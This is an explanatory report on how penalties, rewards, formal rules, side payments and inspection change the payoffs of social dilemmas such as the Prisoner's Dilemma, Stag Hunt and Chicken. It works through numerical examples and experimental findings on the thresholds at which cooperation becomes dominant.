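# Changing a game's payoffs: norms, sanctions, rules and side payments in social dilemmas

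## Games, payoffs and social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do. In *Social Dilemmas* (1980), the psychologist Robyn Dawes describes a small example from Eugene, Oregon, where residents heard appeals to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, and a cyclist breathes the exhaust of everyone who drives, so each resident is better off driving. But if everyone drives, they are all worse off than if everyone had cycled.

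One way out is to change what the choices are worth. A city could fine the drivers or pay the cyclists, or the neighbours could come to despise anyone who drives on a bad day. Explaining exactly what such a change does, and when it is large enough, requires some terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A small example introduces most of these terms.

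### The contribution game

A game has players, choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how well each player does under each combination of choices. For now, we can treat the payoffs as money.

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) gives an example in which two people can each provide one unit of a public good, which both enjoy no matter who paid for it (a street lamp, say). The first unit is worth 4 to each person, and a second is worth a further 3 to each. Providing a unit costs the giver 5.

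If both players contribute, each gains 4 + 3 and gives up 5, for a payoff of 2. If only one contributes, she gains 4 and gives up 5, for a payoff of -1, while the other gains 4 and gives up nothing. If neither contributes, both get 0. In this table and those below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player whose choices label the rows.

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
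| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | -1, 4 |
| **Does not** | 4, -1 | 0, 0 |

A player who wants as much as possible for herself does better by keeping her money, whatever the other player does. If the other contributes, her own unit is the second one, which costs her 5 and is worth 3 to her, so she loses 2 by giving it. If the other does not contribute, her unit is the first, which costs her 5 and is worth 4, so she loses 1. A choice that is best whatever the others do is a dominant strategy, and here not contributing is the dominant strategy for both players.

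A player who is unsure what the other will do still does better on average by not contributing. If she thinks the other will contribute with probability *p*, her expected payoff (the average of her possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities) is 3*p* - 1 if she contributes and 4*p* if she does not. The difference is 1 + *p*, which is positive for every *p*.

So neither contributes, and both get 0. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing her own choice alone. If both contribute, either player can gain 2 by stopping, and if only one contributes, she can gain 1 by stopping.

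The equilibrium, mutual refusal, is inefficient. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off, and mutual contribution is better for both players than mutual refusal. The two outcomes in which only one player contributes are efficient, because any move away from them hurts the player who is getting 4. But if players can transfer payoffs to one another, the efficient outcome is the one with the largest total. The first unit costs 5 and is worth 8 to the two players together, and the second costs 5 and is worth 6, so the total payoff rises from 0 with no contributor to 3 with one and 4 with two. Only mutual contribution is efficient in this stricter sense.

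### Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken

The contribution game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player social dilemma in which not cooperating is the dominant strategy for both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950, to see whether they would learn to reach the Nash equilibrium. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of the prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. In the story, a prosecutor separates two suspects and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, they get longer sentences than if both had kept silent.

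The order of four payoffs makes a game a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player does best by refusing while the other cooperates, second best when both cooperate, third best when both refuse, and worst by cooperating alone. In the contribution game, these payoffs are 4, 2, 0 and -1. A different order makes a different game, and small changes to Jackson and Wilkie's story produce two closely related games that are especially important.

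Suppose one unit is of little use by itself, so the first is worth 3 to each person and the second adds 6, while each unit still costs 5.

| Stag Hunt | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 4, 4 | -2, 3 |
| **Does not** | 3, -2 | 0, 0 |

Each player now does better by contributing if the other contributes (4 against 3) and by refusing if the other refuses (0 against -2). The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, mutual contribution and mutual refusal, and both players prefer the first. The difficulty is that each player needs enough confidence in the other, since with these numbers she should contribute only if she thinks the chance that the other will contribute is above two thirds.

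Suppose instead that the first unit is worth 6 to each person and the second adds 3. The first unit is then valuable enough that a person would pay for it alone.

| Chicken | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Does not** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and both do worst if neither cooperates. The conflict is over which of them has to cooperate. The name comes from two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Biologists call the game Hawk-Dove or Snowdrift, and *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) classes it as only a weak social dilemma because some cooperation survives in equilibrium.

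In all three games, both players prefer mutual contribution to mutual refusal. The games differ in what a self-interested player does, so a remedy that works in one may be useless in another. In the Stag Hunt, a credible assurance that the other player will contribute is enough to make a self-interested player contribute, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the same assurance raises the gain from refusing from 1 to 2.

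### More than two players

Most social dilemmas involve more than two people, and experimenters usually study them with the public goods game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide, all at the same time, how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who gave nothing. A player who gives *g* tokens therefore ends the round with

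20 - *g* + 0.4 × (the total that all four give).

The figure of 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount a contributor gets back for each unit she gives. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the multiplier and the group size. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and splits it four ways, so the return is 1.6 divided by 4, or 0.4.

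A player who gives away a token worth 1 gets back 0.4, so she loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. The game is a social dilemma as long as the giver gets back less than 1 per token and the whole group gets more than 1. If players must give all or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

| Others who give all 20 | Payoff from giving 20 | Payoff from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
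| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

Keeping earns a player 12 more than giving in every row, but four givers earn 32 each, while four keepers earn only 20 each. Dawes generalizes these two facts to define a social dilemma for any number of players. Let D(*m*) be the payoff to a player who refuses to cooperate when *m* players cooperate, and C(*m*) the payoff to a cooperator when *m* players, including her, cooperate. A game of *N* players is a social dilemma if D(*m*) > C(*m* + 1) for every possible number *m* of other cooperators, and D(0) < C(*N*).

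Taking too much from a shared resource can have the same payoff structure as contributing too little to one. Dawes gives the example of a pasture that supports ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each. With an eleventh bull, each weighs only 900 pounds. A herdsman who had one bull and adds the eleventh goes from 1,000 pounds of cattle to 1,800, but the herd's total weight falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

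A free rider enjoys a good while leaving others to provide it. If players of the public goods game cared only about their own tokens, all of them would free ride from the first round, and many do by the last. Fehr and Gächter ran the game for ten rounds, and in the last round, when players could not punish each other, between 53 and 75 percent gave nothing and the rest gave little. Alsobay and colleagues ran hundreds of variants online and found far more generosity, with players who could not punish giving 73 percent of their endowment on average. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 73 percent is an average over whole games, some of which allowed players to chat. In both studies, players on average gave more than the zero expected from purely selfish players.

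### Material payoffs and utility

Players may give because they care about more than the tokens. Several later disputes depend on the difference between material payoff and utility. A player's material payoff is the money or goods that an outcome gives her, before counting feelings, norms or sanctions. Her utility is the value she places on the outcome when everything she cares about is counted.

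People often prefer an option that pays them less. Dawes observes that few people would take $500 and leave a friend with nothing if they could each have $498, and that many would not rob a bank even if they were certain that nobody would ever know. He also describes an experiment he ran with two colleagues, in which groups of eight played a social dilemma once for real money, with a large reward for refusing to cooperate. In the groups that could not talk beforehand, 31 percent of players still cooperated. They could not have been investing in a partner's future goodwill, because there was only one round.

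In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) calls the rules of play and their material results a "game protocol". A game is a protocol plus the preferences of the people who play it. Experimenters control the protocol carefully but very often just assume the preferences. In one of his examples, a proposer can split a sum of money equally or offer a 90/10 split in her own favour. The responder can accept or reject the 90/10 offer, and if she rejects it, both get nothing. The protocol has three possible outcomes, which each player can rank in six orders, so it could be any of 36 different games, even without considering how strongly the players feel. A responder who turns down 10 percent has therefore not necessarily violated game theory, since she may prefer getting nothing to accepting an insulting offer.

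The same holds for the contribution game. Its numbers are material payoffs. Suppose that each player cares about the other half as much as about herself, and so adds half of the other's material payoff to her own. The utilities are then these:

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 3, 3 | 1, 3.5 |
| **Does not** | 3.5, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken. The money is exactly as before, but a player who expects the other to refuse now prefers to contribute.

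Whether it is true that "people cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemmas" depends on what the payoffs represent. If they are material, the statement is true and well documented. If they are utilities, it is close to a contradiction on Dawes's account, because he holds that whatever a person chooses has by definition the greater utility for her. Someone who cooperates was therefore not facing a dilemma in terms of her own utilities. Under that definition utility no longer explains much, because a utility inferred only from a person's choice cannot also be the reason for that choice. Researchers recover some explanatory power by specifying a utility function and checking how well it fits. *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (2020) compares six such functions, the best of which accounted for about 80 percent of the subjects' behavior.

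### Three kinds of solution

In a 1998 review of research on social dilemmas, the sociologist Peter Kollock sorted the proposed solutions into three kinds. Motivational solutions rely on players who give some weight to what happens to others. The half-weight players above are an example, and they also show the limits of such solutions, since each would still refuse to contribute if she expected the other to contribute (refusing is worth 3.5 to her, contributing 3).

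Strategic solutions assume self-interested players and leave the game unchanged. They work through the players' responses to one another, usually over many rounds. Suppose that two people play the contribution game repeatedly, and that each contributes until the other refuses once, then never contributes again. A player who refuses gets 4 instead of 2 in that round, but 0 instead of 2 in every later round. If there is at least an even chance of another round after each one, a player can expect no net gain from refusing.

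Reciprocity works best with two players. Dawes points out that in a larger group, the harm from one refusal to cooperate spreads over many people and the culprit may be anonymous. A player also can't easily punish a single free rider, because if she stops contributing, she hurts everyone else as well.

Structural solutions change the rules or the payoffs so that the dilemma shrinks or disappears. The simplest example is a fine for refusing to cooperate. Another is the payments Jackson and Wilkie study, which players promise one another before the game begins. The rest of this report covers structural solutions. The boundary between them and the other two kinds is disputed, because a player who fines her neighbour may have changed the game or may only have made a move in a larger one.

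## How much a payoff must change to alter the ranking of outcomes

A self-interested player in the contribution game has two reasons to refuse. Refusing gains her 2 if the other player contributes, and avoids a loss of 1 if the other player refuses. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) calls the first payoff difference "greed" and the second "fear", regardless of what the players feel.

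If the other player contributes with probability *p*, the expected gain from refusing is *p* times greed plus (1 - *p*) times fear. In the contribution game this is 2*p* + (1 - *p*), or 1 + *p*, as found earlier. The values of greed and fear also distinguish the three games of the previous section.

| Game | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution game (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 2 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | -1 | 2 |
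| Chicken | 2 | -1 |

A negative number means a player would lose by refusing in that situation. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), players may refuse out of greed alone in Chicken, fear alone in the Stag Hunt, and both in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When both numbers are negative, cooperating is the dominant strategy and there is no dilemma, according to the classification of two-player games in *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024). So a sanction solves a Prisoner's Dilemma completely if it pushes both greed and fear below zero.

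### How large a penalty must be

Suppose an outsider penalizes everyone who refuses. The penalty lowers a refuser's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does, so it reduces greed and fear equally. A penalty of *f* leaves the contribution game with greed of 2 - *f* and fear of 1 - *f*. If the outsider penalizes refusers only some of the time, the penalty has to be larger.

If *f* is less than 1, both stay positive and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Self-interested players still refuse, and now they incur the penalty. A penalty of 0.5 leaves each of them worse off, with -0.5 instead of the 0 they would get without it.

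A penalty of 1.5 removes fear but leaves some greed.

| Penalty of 1.5 | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | -1, 2.5 |
| **Does not** | 2.5, -1 | -1.5, -1.5 |

The resulting game is Chicken. A player who expects the other to refuse now prefers to contribute, since losing 1 is better than losing 1.5. But a player who expects the other to contribute still prefers to refuse and pay the penalty, because that leaves her with 2.5 instead of 2. In each of the two equilibria in which players choose with certainty, one player contributes and the other refuses.

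A penalty of 2.5 removes both.

| Penalty of 2.5 | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | -1, 1.5 |
| **Does not** | 1.5, -1 | -2.5, -2.5 |

Contributing now gives a higher payoff whether the other player contributes (2 against 1.5) or doesn't (-1 against -2.5), so both players contribute. Each gets 2, and neither incurs the penalty.

When the penalty *f* is between 1 and 2, its size determines the level of cooperation. *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Helbing and Lozano, 2009) models a large population in which a behavior spreads whenever its payoff is above average. If we put the contribution game's payoffs into the paper's equation, the share of contributors settles at *f* - 1. A penalty of 1.1 produces 10 percent contributors, 1.5 produces half, and 1.9 produces 90 percent.

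In the contribution game, greed is larger than fear because the second unit of the public good is worth less than the first. Suppose instead that the first unit is worth 3 to each person, the second adds 4, and contributing still costs 5. Each person still gets 2 if both contribute, but if only one does, she gets -2 and the other gets 3. Greed is now 1 and fear is 2, so the same penalty of 1.5 has a different effect.

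| Penalty of 1.5, larger second unit | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | -2, 1.5 |
| **Does not** | 1.5, -2 | -1.5, -1.5 |

This is a Stag Hunt. The penalty has removed greed but left some fear, so each player wants to do whatever the other does. In Helbing and Lozano's model, such a population stays at universal refusal until a disturbance pushes the share of cooperators past a critical point, and then it moves to universal cooperation.

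The general rule for a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore:

- A penalty smaller than both greed and fear changes nobody's choice.
- A penalty between the two yields Chicken if greed is larger, and a Stag Hunt if fear is larger.
- A penalty larger than both makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

Greed and fear are equal when cooperating costs a fixed amount and gives the other player a fixed benefit, whatever that player does. There is then no middle range of penalties, and any penalty larger than the cost makes both players switch from refusing to cooperating.

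### Rewards of the same size

A reward for contributing changes the same comparisons as a penalty for refusing. If the outsider pays 2.5 to anyone who contributes, the game becomes:

| Reward of 2.5 | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 4.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 4 |
| **Does not** | 4, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

A player gains 0.5 by contributing if the other contributes and 1.5 if the other refuses, as she did under the penalty of 2.5. Only the difference between her payoffs from the two choices matters, so combining a fine of 1 for refusing with a bonus of 1.5 for contributing would be just as effective.

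The totals, however, are very different.

| Total for the two players | Both contribute | One contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 | -5 |
| Reward of 2.5 | 9 | 5.5 | 0 |

When both players contribute under the reward, they have 9 only because an outsider has supplied 5. A penalty that works takes nothing from the players because it is never imposed, but a reward that works must be paid every time. When the sanction is too small to change anyone's choice, the penalty is imposed and the reward is not paid. Two players who refuse to contribute then lose 1 between them if the penalty is 0.5 each, whereas with a reward of 0.5 they lose nothing and the outsider pays nothing.

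### Changing the payoffs of one player only

So far both players have faced the same sanction. Suppose instead that the penalty of 2.5 applies only to the row player.

| Penalty on the row player only | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | -1, 4 |
| **Does not** | 1.5, -1 | -2.5, 0 |

Contributing is now dominant for her, but refusing is still dominant for the other player. She contributes alone and gets -1, while he gets 4. Their total payoff has risen from 0 to 3, but she is worse off than before the penalty. Even the smaller penalty of 1.5 would have had this effect, since she can be sure he will refuse and would rather lose 1 than 1.5.

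The outcome is also hard to leave. In *From Tragedy to Win-win* (2018), Bruns points out that a player who already has his best outcome has no incentive to change the game further. Extending the penalty to him would lower his payoff from 4 to 2. Bruns warns that a reform introduced one side at a time can get "stuck" halfway, and that someone acting in bad faith might aim for this position.

A one-sided change is less harmful when the other player finances it. *Transformations of normal form games by preplay offers for payments among players* (Goranko, 2012) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they refuse, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 5. If one player makes a binding promise to pay the other 2 for cooperating, cooperating becomes dominant for the recipient. The payer still refuses, because he owes the 2 whether or not he cooperates.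 The payer ends with 3 and the recipient with 2, both more than the 1 they would otherwise have got. If the recipient makes the payer the same promise, both cooperate and get 4. Unlike a fine or a bonus from outside, these payments only move money between the players, so the total in each cell stays the same.

In a Stag Hunt, changing one player's payoffs can be enough to get both to cooperate. In the previous section's example, a penalty of 2.5 on one player for not contributing makes contributing dominant for her. If the other player knows this, he prefers to contribute as well, since he gets 4 by contributing and 3 by not contributing. Both then get 4, and neither incurs the penalty.

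### The map of two-by-two games

In *The Topology of the 2x2 Games* (2005), Goforth and Robinson arranged all the games with two players and two choices each into a "periodic table". They ignored the sizes of the payoffs and recorded only how each player ranks the four outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. Without ties, each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 576 combinations. Relabeling a player's choices does not make a new game, so these reduce to 144 games.

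Two games are neighbours on this map if swapping two adjacent ranks of one player turns one game into the other. Each player has three possible swaps (4 with 3, 3 with 2, and 2 with 1), so each game has six neighbours. Bruns uses the map to trace routes out of social dilemmas. In the four games that matter most here, both players have the same ranking.

| Game | Both cooperate | She cooperates alone | She refuses alone | Both refuse |
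|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Concord | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The penalty of 2.5 turned the contribution game into what Bruns calls Concord. In this game without conflict, cooperating is dominant for both players, and mutual cooperation gives each her best outcome.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's best outcome is refusing alone and her second best is mutual cooperation. Swapping these two removes greed and turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Her third-best outcome is mutual refusal and her worst is cooperating alone. Swapping these removes fear and turns the game into Chicken. Turning a Prisoner's Dilemma into Concord takes both swaps for each player. Chicken needs only the first swap to become Concord, and the Stag Hunt needs only the second.

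As a uniform penalty rises from zero, the contribution game becomes Chicken and then Concord, because fear is smaller than greed and disappears first. For the game to become a Stag Hunt on the way to Concord instead, the penalty has to depend on what the other player does, as the disapproval behind many social norms does. If a penalty of 2.5 applies only when a player refuses while the other contributes, greed falls to -0.5 and fear stays at 1, making the game a Stag Hunt.

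| Penalty of 2.5 for refusing alone | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | -1, 1.5 |
| **Does not** | 1.5, -1 | 0, 0 |

*Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls the Stag Hunt a "stepping stone" between the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which cooperation is best for everyone, but players can get stuck in the Stag Hunt too. The penalty has removed the reward for exploiting a contributor, so mutual contribution is now an equilibrium and the best outcome for both players. However, mutual refusal, where they started, is also an equilibrium. A player who contributes while the other refuses still gets -1 instead of 0. As in the earlier Stag Hunt, she needs to be more than two-thirds confident that the other will contribute. If she cares most about avoiding the worst outcome, she will refuse, even though she would rather that both contributed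 and may believe that the other feels the same way.

Swapping the bottom two ranks removes the need for trust. A penalty of more than 1 for mutual refusal would do this, as would a promise of more than 1 in compensation to anyone who contributes alone. If a lone contributor receives 1.5, she ends with 0.5, which is more than the 0 from mutual refusal. Contributing is then dominant, so both players contribute and nobody claims the compensation.

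### What the ranks leave out

A map of ranks shows which comparisons have to change, but not by how much. Multiplying every payoff in the contribution game by 100 leaves the game in the same place on the map, but raises the penalty needed to make cooperation dominant from just over 2 to just over 200. The number of swaps is therefore a poor guide to how much payoffs must change. Even a single swap can require a large change if greed is large, which qualifies Bruns's suggestion that Chicken may be easier to solve than the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is only one swap from Concord.

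In the Stag Hunt just described, any penalty between 2 and 4 for refusing alone gives the same ranking of outcomes, but a larger penalty lowers the confidence a player needs that the other will contribute. The player must be about 91 percent confident at a penalty of 2.1, but only 40 percent at 3.5. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma* (2023) finds the same pattern in a population model with two stable states, full cooperation and no cooperation. Heavier punishment lets the population reach full cooperation from a smaller initial share of cooperators.

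Kitts and colleagues showed by simulation that the size of a payoff change can matter even when the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their simulated players sit on a grid, play against eight neighbours and then copy the highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than they did. The researchers varied greed and fear over a wide range without changing the order of the payoffs. In some parts of the range a small change had a large effect on long-run cooperation, and in others a large change had very little effect. Some reductions in fear left cooperation higher even after the researchers had fully reversed them. The thresholds above still hold for players who work out their best choice, but players who copy successful neighbours can respond to a payoff change that leaves refusal dominant.

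Conversely, some changes in rank don't affect behavior. Once the uniform penalty in the contribution game passes 5, refusing alone becomes worse than contributing alone, so the middle two ranks swap and the game moves to another place on the map. But players act the same as before, because contributing was already dominant at any penalty above 2.

### Thresholds with many players

In a game with *N* > 2 players, the penalty needed to make a player cooperate can depend on how many others cooperate. A player who refuses when *k* others cooperate gets D(*k*), and would get C(*k* + 1) by joining them. To make cooperation dominant, the penalty for refusing must exceed the largest value of D(*k*) - C(*k* + 1). If it exceeds only D(*N* - 1) - C(*N*), the gain from being the one person who refuses, then universal cooperation is an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria.

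The standard public goods game is simpler, because a player loses the same amount by giving a token however much the others give. Greed and fear are equal, and there is just one threshold. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, derive it for a penalty of *s* on each token that a player keeps. A kept token is then worth 1 - *s* to her. A token she gives returns *m*, the marginal per capita return. She does better by giving if *m* > 1 - *s*, which is the same as

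*s* > 1 - *m*.

One experiment used groups of five, with 20 points for each member and a return of 0.4 per point contributed, so the threshold was 0.6. It tested one penalty above the threshold and one below.

| Penalty per point kept | Value of a point kept | Value of a point given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the penalty of 0.8, self-interested players give everything, and each earns 40 points before the cost of running the scheme. With the penalty of 0.4, they keep everything, and each ends with 12 points, compared with 20 without a penalty.

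The threshold also depends on the size of the group. In the four-player game of the previous section, the penalty must exceed 0.6 per token kept. If sixteen players share a fund with the same multiplier of 1.6, each gets back 0.1 per token, so the penalty must exceed 0.9. The threshold stays below 1 however large the group becomes, so a penalty of 1 per token kept is always enough.

Real players respond strongly once a penalty passes the threshold. Putterman, Tyran and Kamei, in *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes* (2010), ran a game with a return of 0.3, which put the threshold at 0.7. Groups of five students voted every four rounds on the size of the penalty and on how much a player had to give to avoid it. By the last twelve rounds, seven of the eight groups had chosen to penalize every point kept at a rate above the threshold. Players in those seven groups gave all 20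 points in 419 of their 420 decisions in those rounds, and gave 19 in the other. In comparison groups without penalties, contributions started at about 40 percent of the endowment and then declined.

Putterman and colleagues also found that whether a penalty exceeded 0.7 predicted contributions at least as well as its exact size did. We would expect this if only the threshold mattered. But the groups chose their own penalties, and the more cooperative groups may have chosen higher ones, so the researchers treat the estimates as provisional.

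All these thresholds apply to players who care only about their material payoffs. For people who also care about others, a smaller penalty can be enough. The previous section described a player who counts half of the other's payoff as her own. She gains only 0.5 by refusing when the other contributes, and nothing by refusing when the other refuses. A penalty of just over 0.5 therefore makes contributing dominant for her, while a selfish player would need a penalty of more than 2.

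Markussen and colleagues make a similar point about penalties too small to deter a selfish player. Some people get satisfaction from giving, and a small penalty on keeping may be enough to make them give. If giving a point is worth an extra 0.25 to someone in their experiment, she values giving it at 0.65. A penalty of 0.4 lowers the value of keeping the point to 0.6, so she prefers to give. People who contribute only if enough others do may then contribute too.

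## Formal rules and penalties set by an authority

In practice, someone has to notice a refusal and impose the penalty, though the previous section treated penalties as automatic. Groups often give this job to an authority that enforces formal rules. A formal rule states what is required or permitted and the consequence for breaking it, and someone is assigned to apply that consequence.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) doubted that appeals to conscience could protect a shared resource, and recommended "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" instead. He gave the example of a bank robber, who acts as if the bank were a commons, and nobody expects to stop him by talking about responsibility. The coercion can be mild, as with parking meters and fines, which don't forbid drivers to stay all day but make it expensive.

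The word "mutual" matters because, in the contribution game, both players gain from a large enough penalty that applies to both, but each would gain more from one that applied only to the other. A later section covers the problems of choosing and funding the authority.

### The fine and the chance of detection

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) assumed that a person breaks a rule if she expects more utility from breaking it than from her other options. If she cares only about her average payoff, she weighs the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection.

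A player in the contribution game gains at most 2 by refusing, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2 to make contributing dominant. With a fine of 10, this requires a detection rate above 20 percent. If the rate for that fine is between 10 and 20 percent, the game is Chicken, and below 10 percent both players still refuse. A fine of 5 would require a detection rate above 40 percent, and a fine of 100 would require one just over 2 percent.

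These figures assume that players are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. Suppose instead that a player dislikes risk and counts every unit below zero double. If she refuses while the other contributes, she gets 4 when she is not detected and -6 when she is fined, which she counts as -12. At a detection rate of *q*, refusing is worth 4(1 - *q*) - 12*q*, or 4 - 16*q*. When *q* exceeds 12.5 percent, this is less than the 2 she gets by contributing. A player who enjoys risk might count losses at only half their size, which would make the threshold much higher.

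| Attitude to risk | Detection rate needed with a fine of 10 |
|---|---|
| Averse (losses count double) | 12.5% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| Seeking (losses count half) | 29% |

Attitudes to risk also determine whether an authority should raise the fine or the detection rate. If the detection rate is 15 percent, doubling it lowers the value of refusing for the risk-seeking player from 2.95 to 1.9, so she contributes. Doubling the fine instead lowers that value only to 2.2, so she still refuses, even though both changes raise the expected penalty from 1.5 to 3. The risk-averse player responds more to the fine. If the detection rate is 10 percent, deterring her requires raising that rate by 25 percent or the fine by only 20 percent.

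Becker proved that raising the certainty of punishment by a given percentage deters risk-seekers more than raising its severity by the same percentage, while the reverse is true for risk-averse people and the two are equally effective for risk-neutral people. He noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed certainty mattered more, and he cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States that usually supported this belief. He inferred that offenders are, on the whole, risk-seekers. That inference depends on his model, because someone who gives little weight to the later years of a long prison sentence would also respond more to certainty, even if they did not seek risk.

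Becker's main question was how much enforcement is worth paying for. He added up the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, and looked for the policy that minimized the total. This policy usually leaves some offences undeterred, because catching the last few offenders costs more than it saves.

By the same reasoning, if offenders are risk-neutral, an authority can halve the detection rate, double the fine and get the same number of offences for less money. Detection requires spending on police and courts, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives what the offender pays. The authority can repeat this until it catches very few offenders and the fines are large enough to ruin them.

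Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) models a similar problem where the law is unclear. Higher fines may make authorities less willing to punish, which weakens the deterrent. A fine of 100 at a nominal detection rate of 2 percent can therefore deter less than a fine of 10 at 20 percent, even if offenders are risk-neutral.

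### When the inspector is also a player

The detection rate, treated so far as fixed by policy, also depends on inspectors, who respond to incentives and may inspect less when they expect to find little. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) compares someone without an umbrella deciding whether to stay at home with a driver deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain is fixed, but the police are making a decision of their own. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the second problem like the first.

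The inspection game makes the argument precise. A player gains *g* by violating a rule and pays a fine *f* if an inspector catches her. An inspection costs the inspector *c*, and catching a violator is worth *b* to him. The table lists the player's payoffs first, measured relative to her payoff from complying.

| | Inspects | Does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Violates** | *g* - *f*, *b* - *c* | *g*, 0 |
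| **Complies** | 0, -*c* | 0, 0 |

If the fine exceeds the gain from violating, and catching a violator is worth more to the inspector than an inspection costs, there is no equilibrium in which both players choose an action with certainty. If the other player violates, the inspector wants to inspect, and if he inspects, she wants to comply. But if she complies, he wants to stop inspecting, and then she wants to violate again.

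The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both players choose at random. Each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between their options, since a player who preferred one option would stop randomizing.

- The inspector is indifferent when the violation rate times *b* equals *c*, so the violation rate is *c*/*b*.
- The player is indifferent when the inspection rate times *f* equals *g*, so the inspection rate is *g*/*f*.

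The fine appears only in the second formula. If a player in the contribution game can count on the other to contribute, *g* is 2. With a fine of 10, an inspection cost of 1 and a catch value of 4, the inspector inspects 20 percent of the time and the player refuses 25 percent of the time. If the fine doubles to 20, the inspector inspects 10 percent of the time and the player still refuses 25 percent of the time.

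In Becker's model, where the detection rate stays fixed at 20 percent, doubling the fine would stop her from ever refusing. Here, if she stopped refusing, the inspector would find no violations and would inspect less until refusing was worthwhile for her again. The higher fine therefore reduces inspections but not the violation rate. To lower the violation rate, the authority has to make inspections cheaper or catches more valuable to the inspector. Halving the cost of an inspection, for example, halves the violation rate to 12.5 percent.

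### Where the result stops holding

Tsebelis's conclusion drew several replies. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that it holds in some cases and fails in others. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that when the two sides choose at the same time, the conclusion holds only if their options are discrete (such as inspecting or not) and the changes in payoffs are small enough.

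In the numerical example, if the fine is only 1.5, the player does better by refusing even when an inspection is certain, so she always refuses. Raising the fine to 2.5 lowers her refusal rate from 100 to 25 percent, but further increases don't change it. If an inspection costs the inspector more than catching a refusal is worth, the inspector never inspects, so no fine has any effect.

With more than two levels of compliance, the relation between the fines also matters. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) gives the general conditions. For example, a factory can install a good filter for 2, a cheap one for 1, or none, and the law requires the good one. The agency thinks a missing filter is worth an inspection but a cheap one isn't. In this example, the fine for having no filter is above 2.

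If the fine for a cheap filter is more than half the fine for no filter, the factory randomizes between the good filter and no filter. If it is less than half, the factory randomizes between the cheap filter and no filter. Doubling both fines halves the inspection rate but doesn't change the factory's behavior, while changing the ratio between the fines can switch the factory from one mix to the other.

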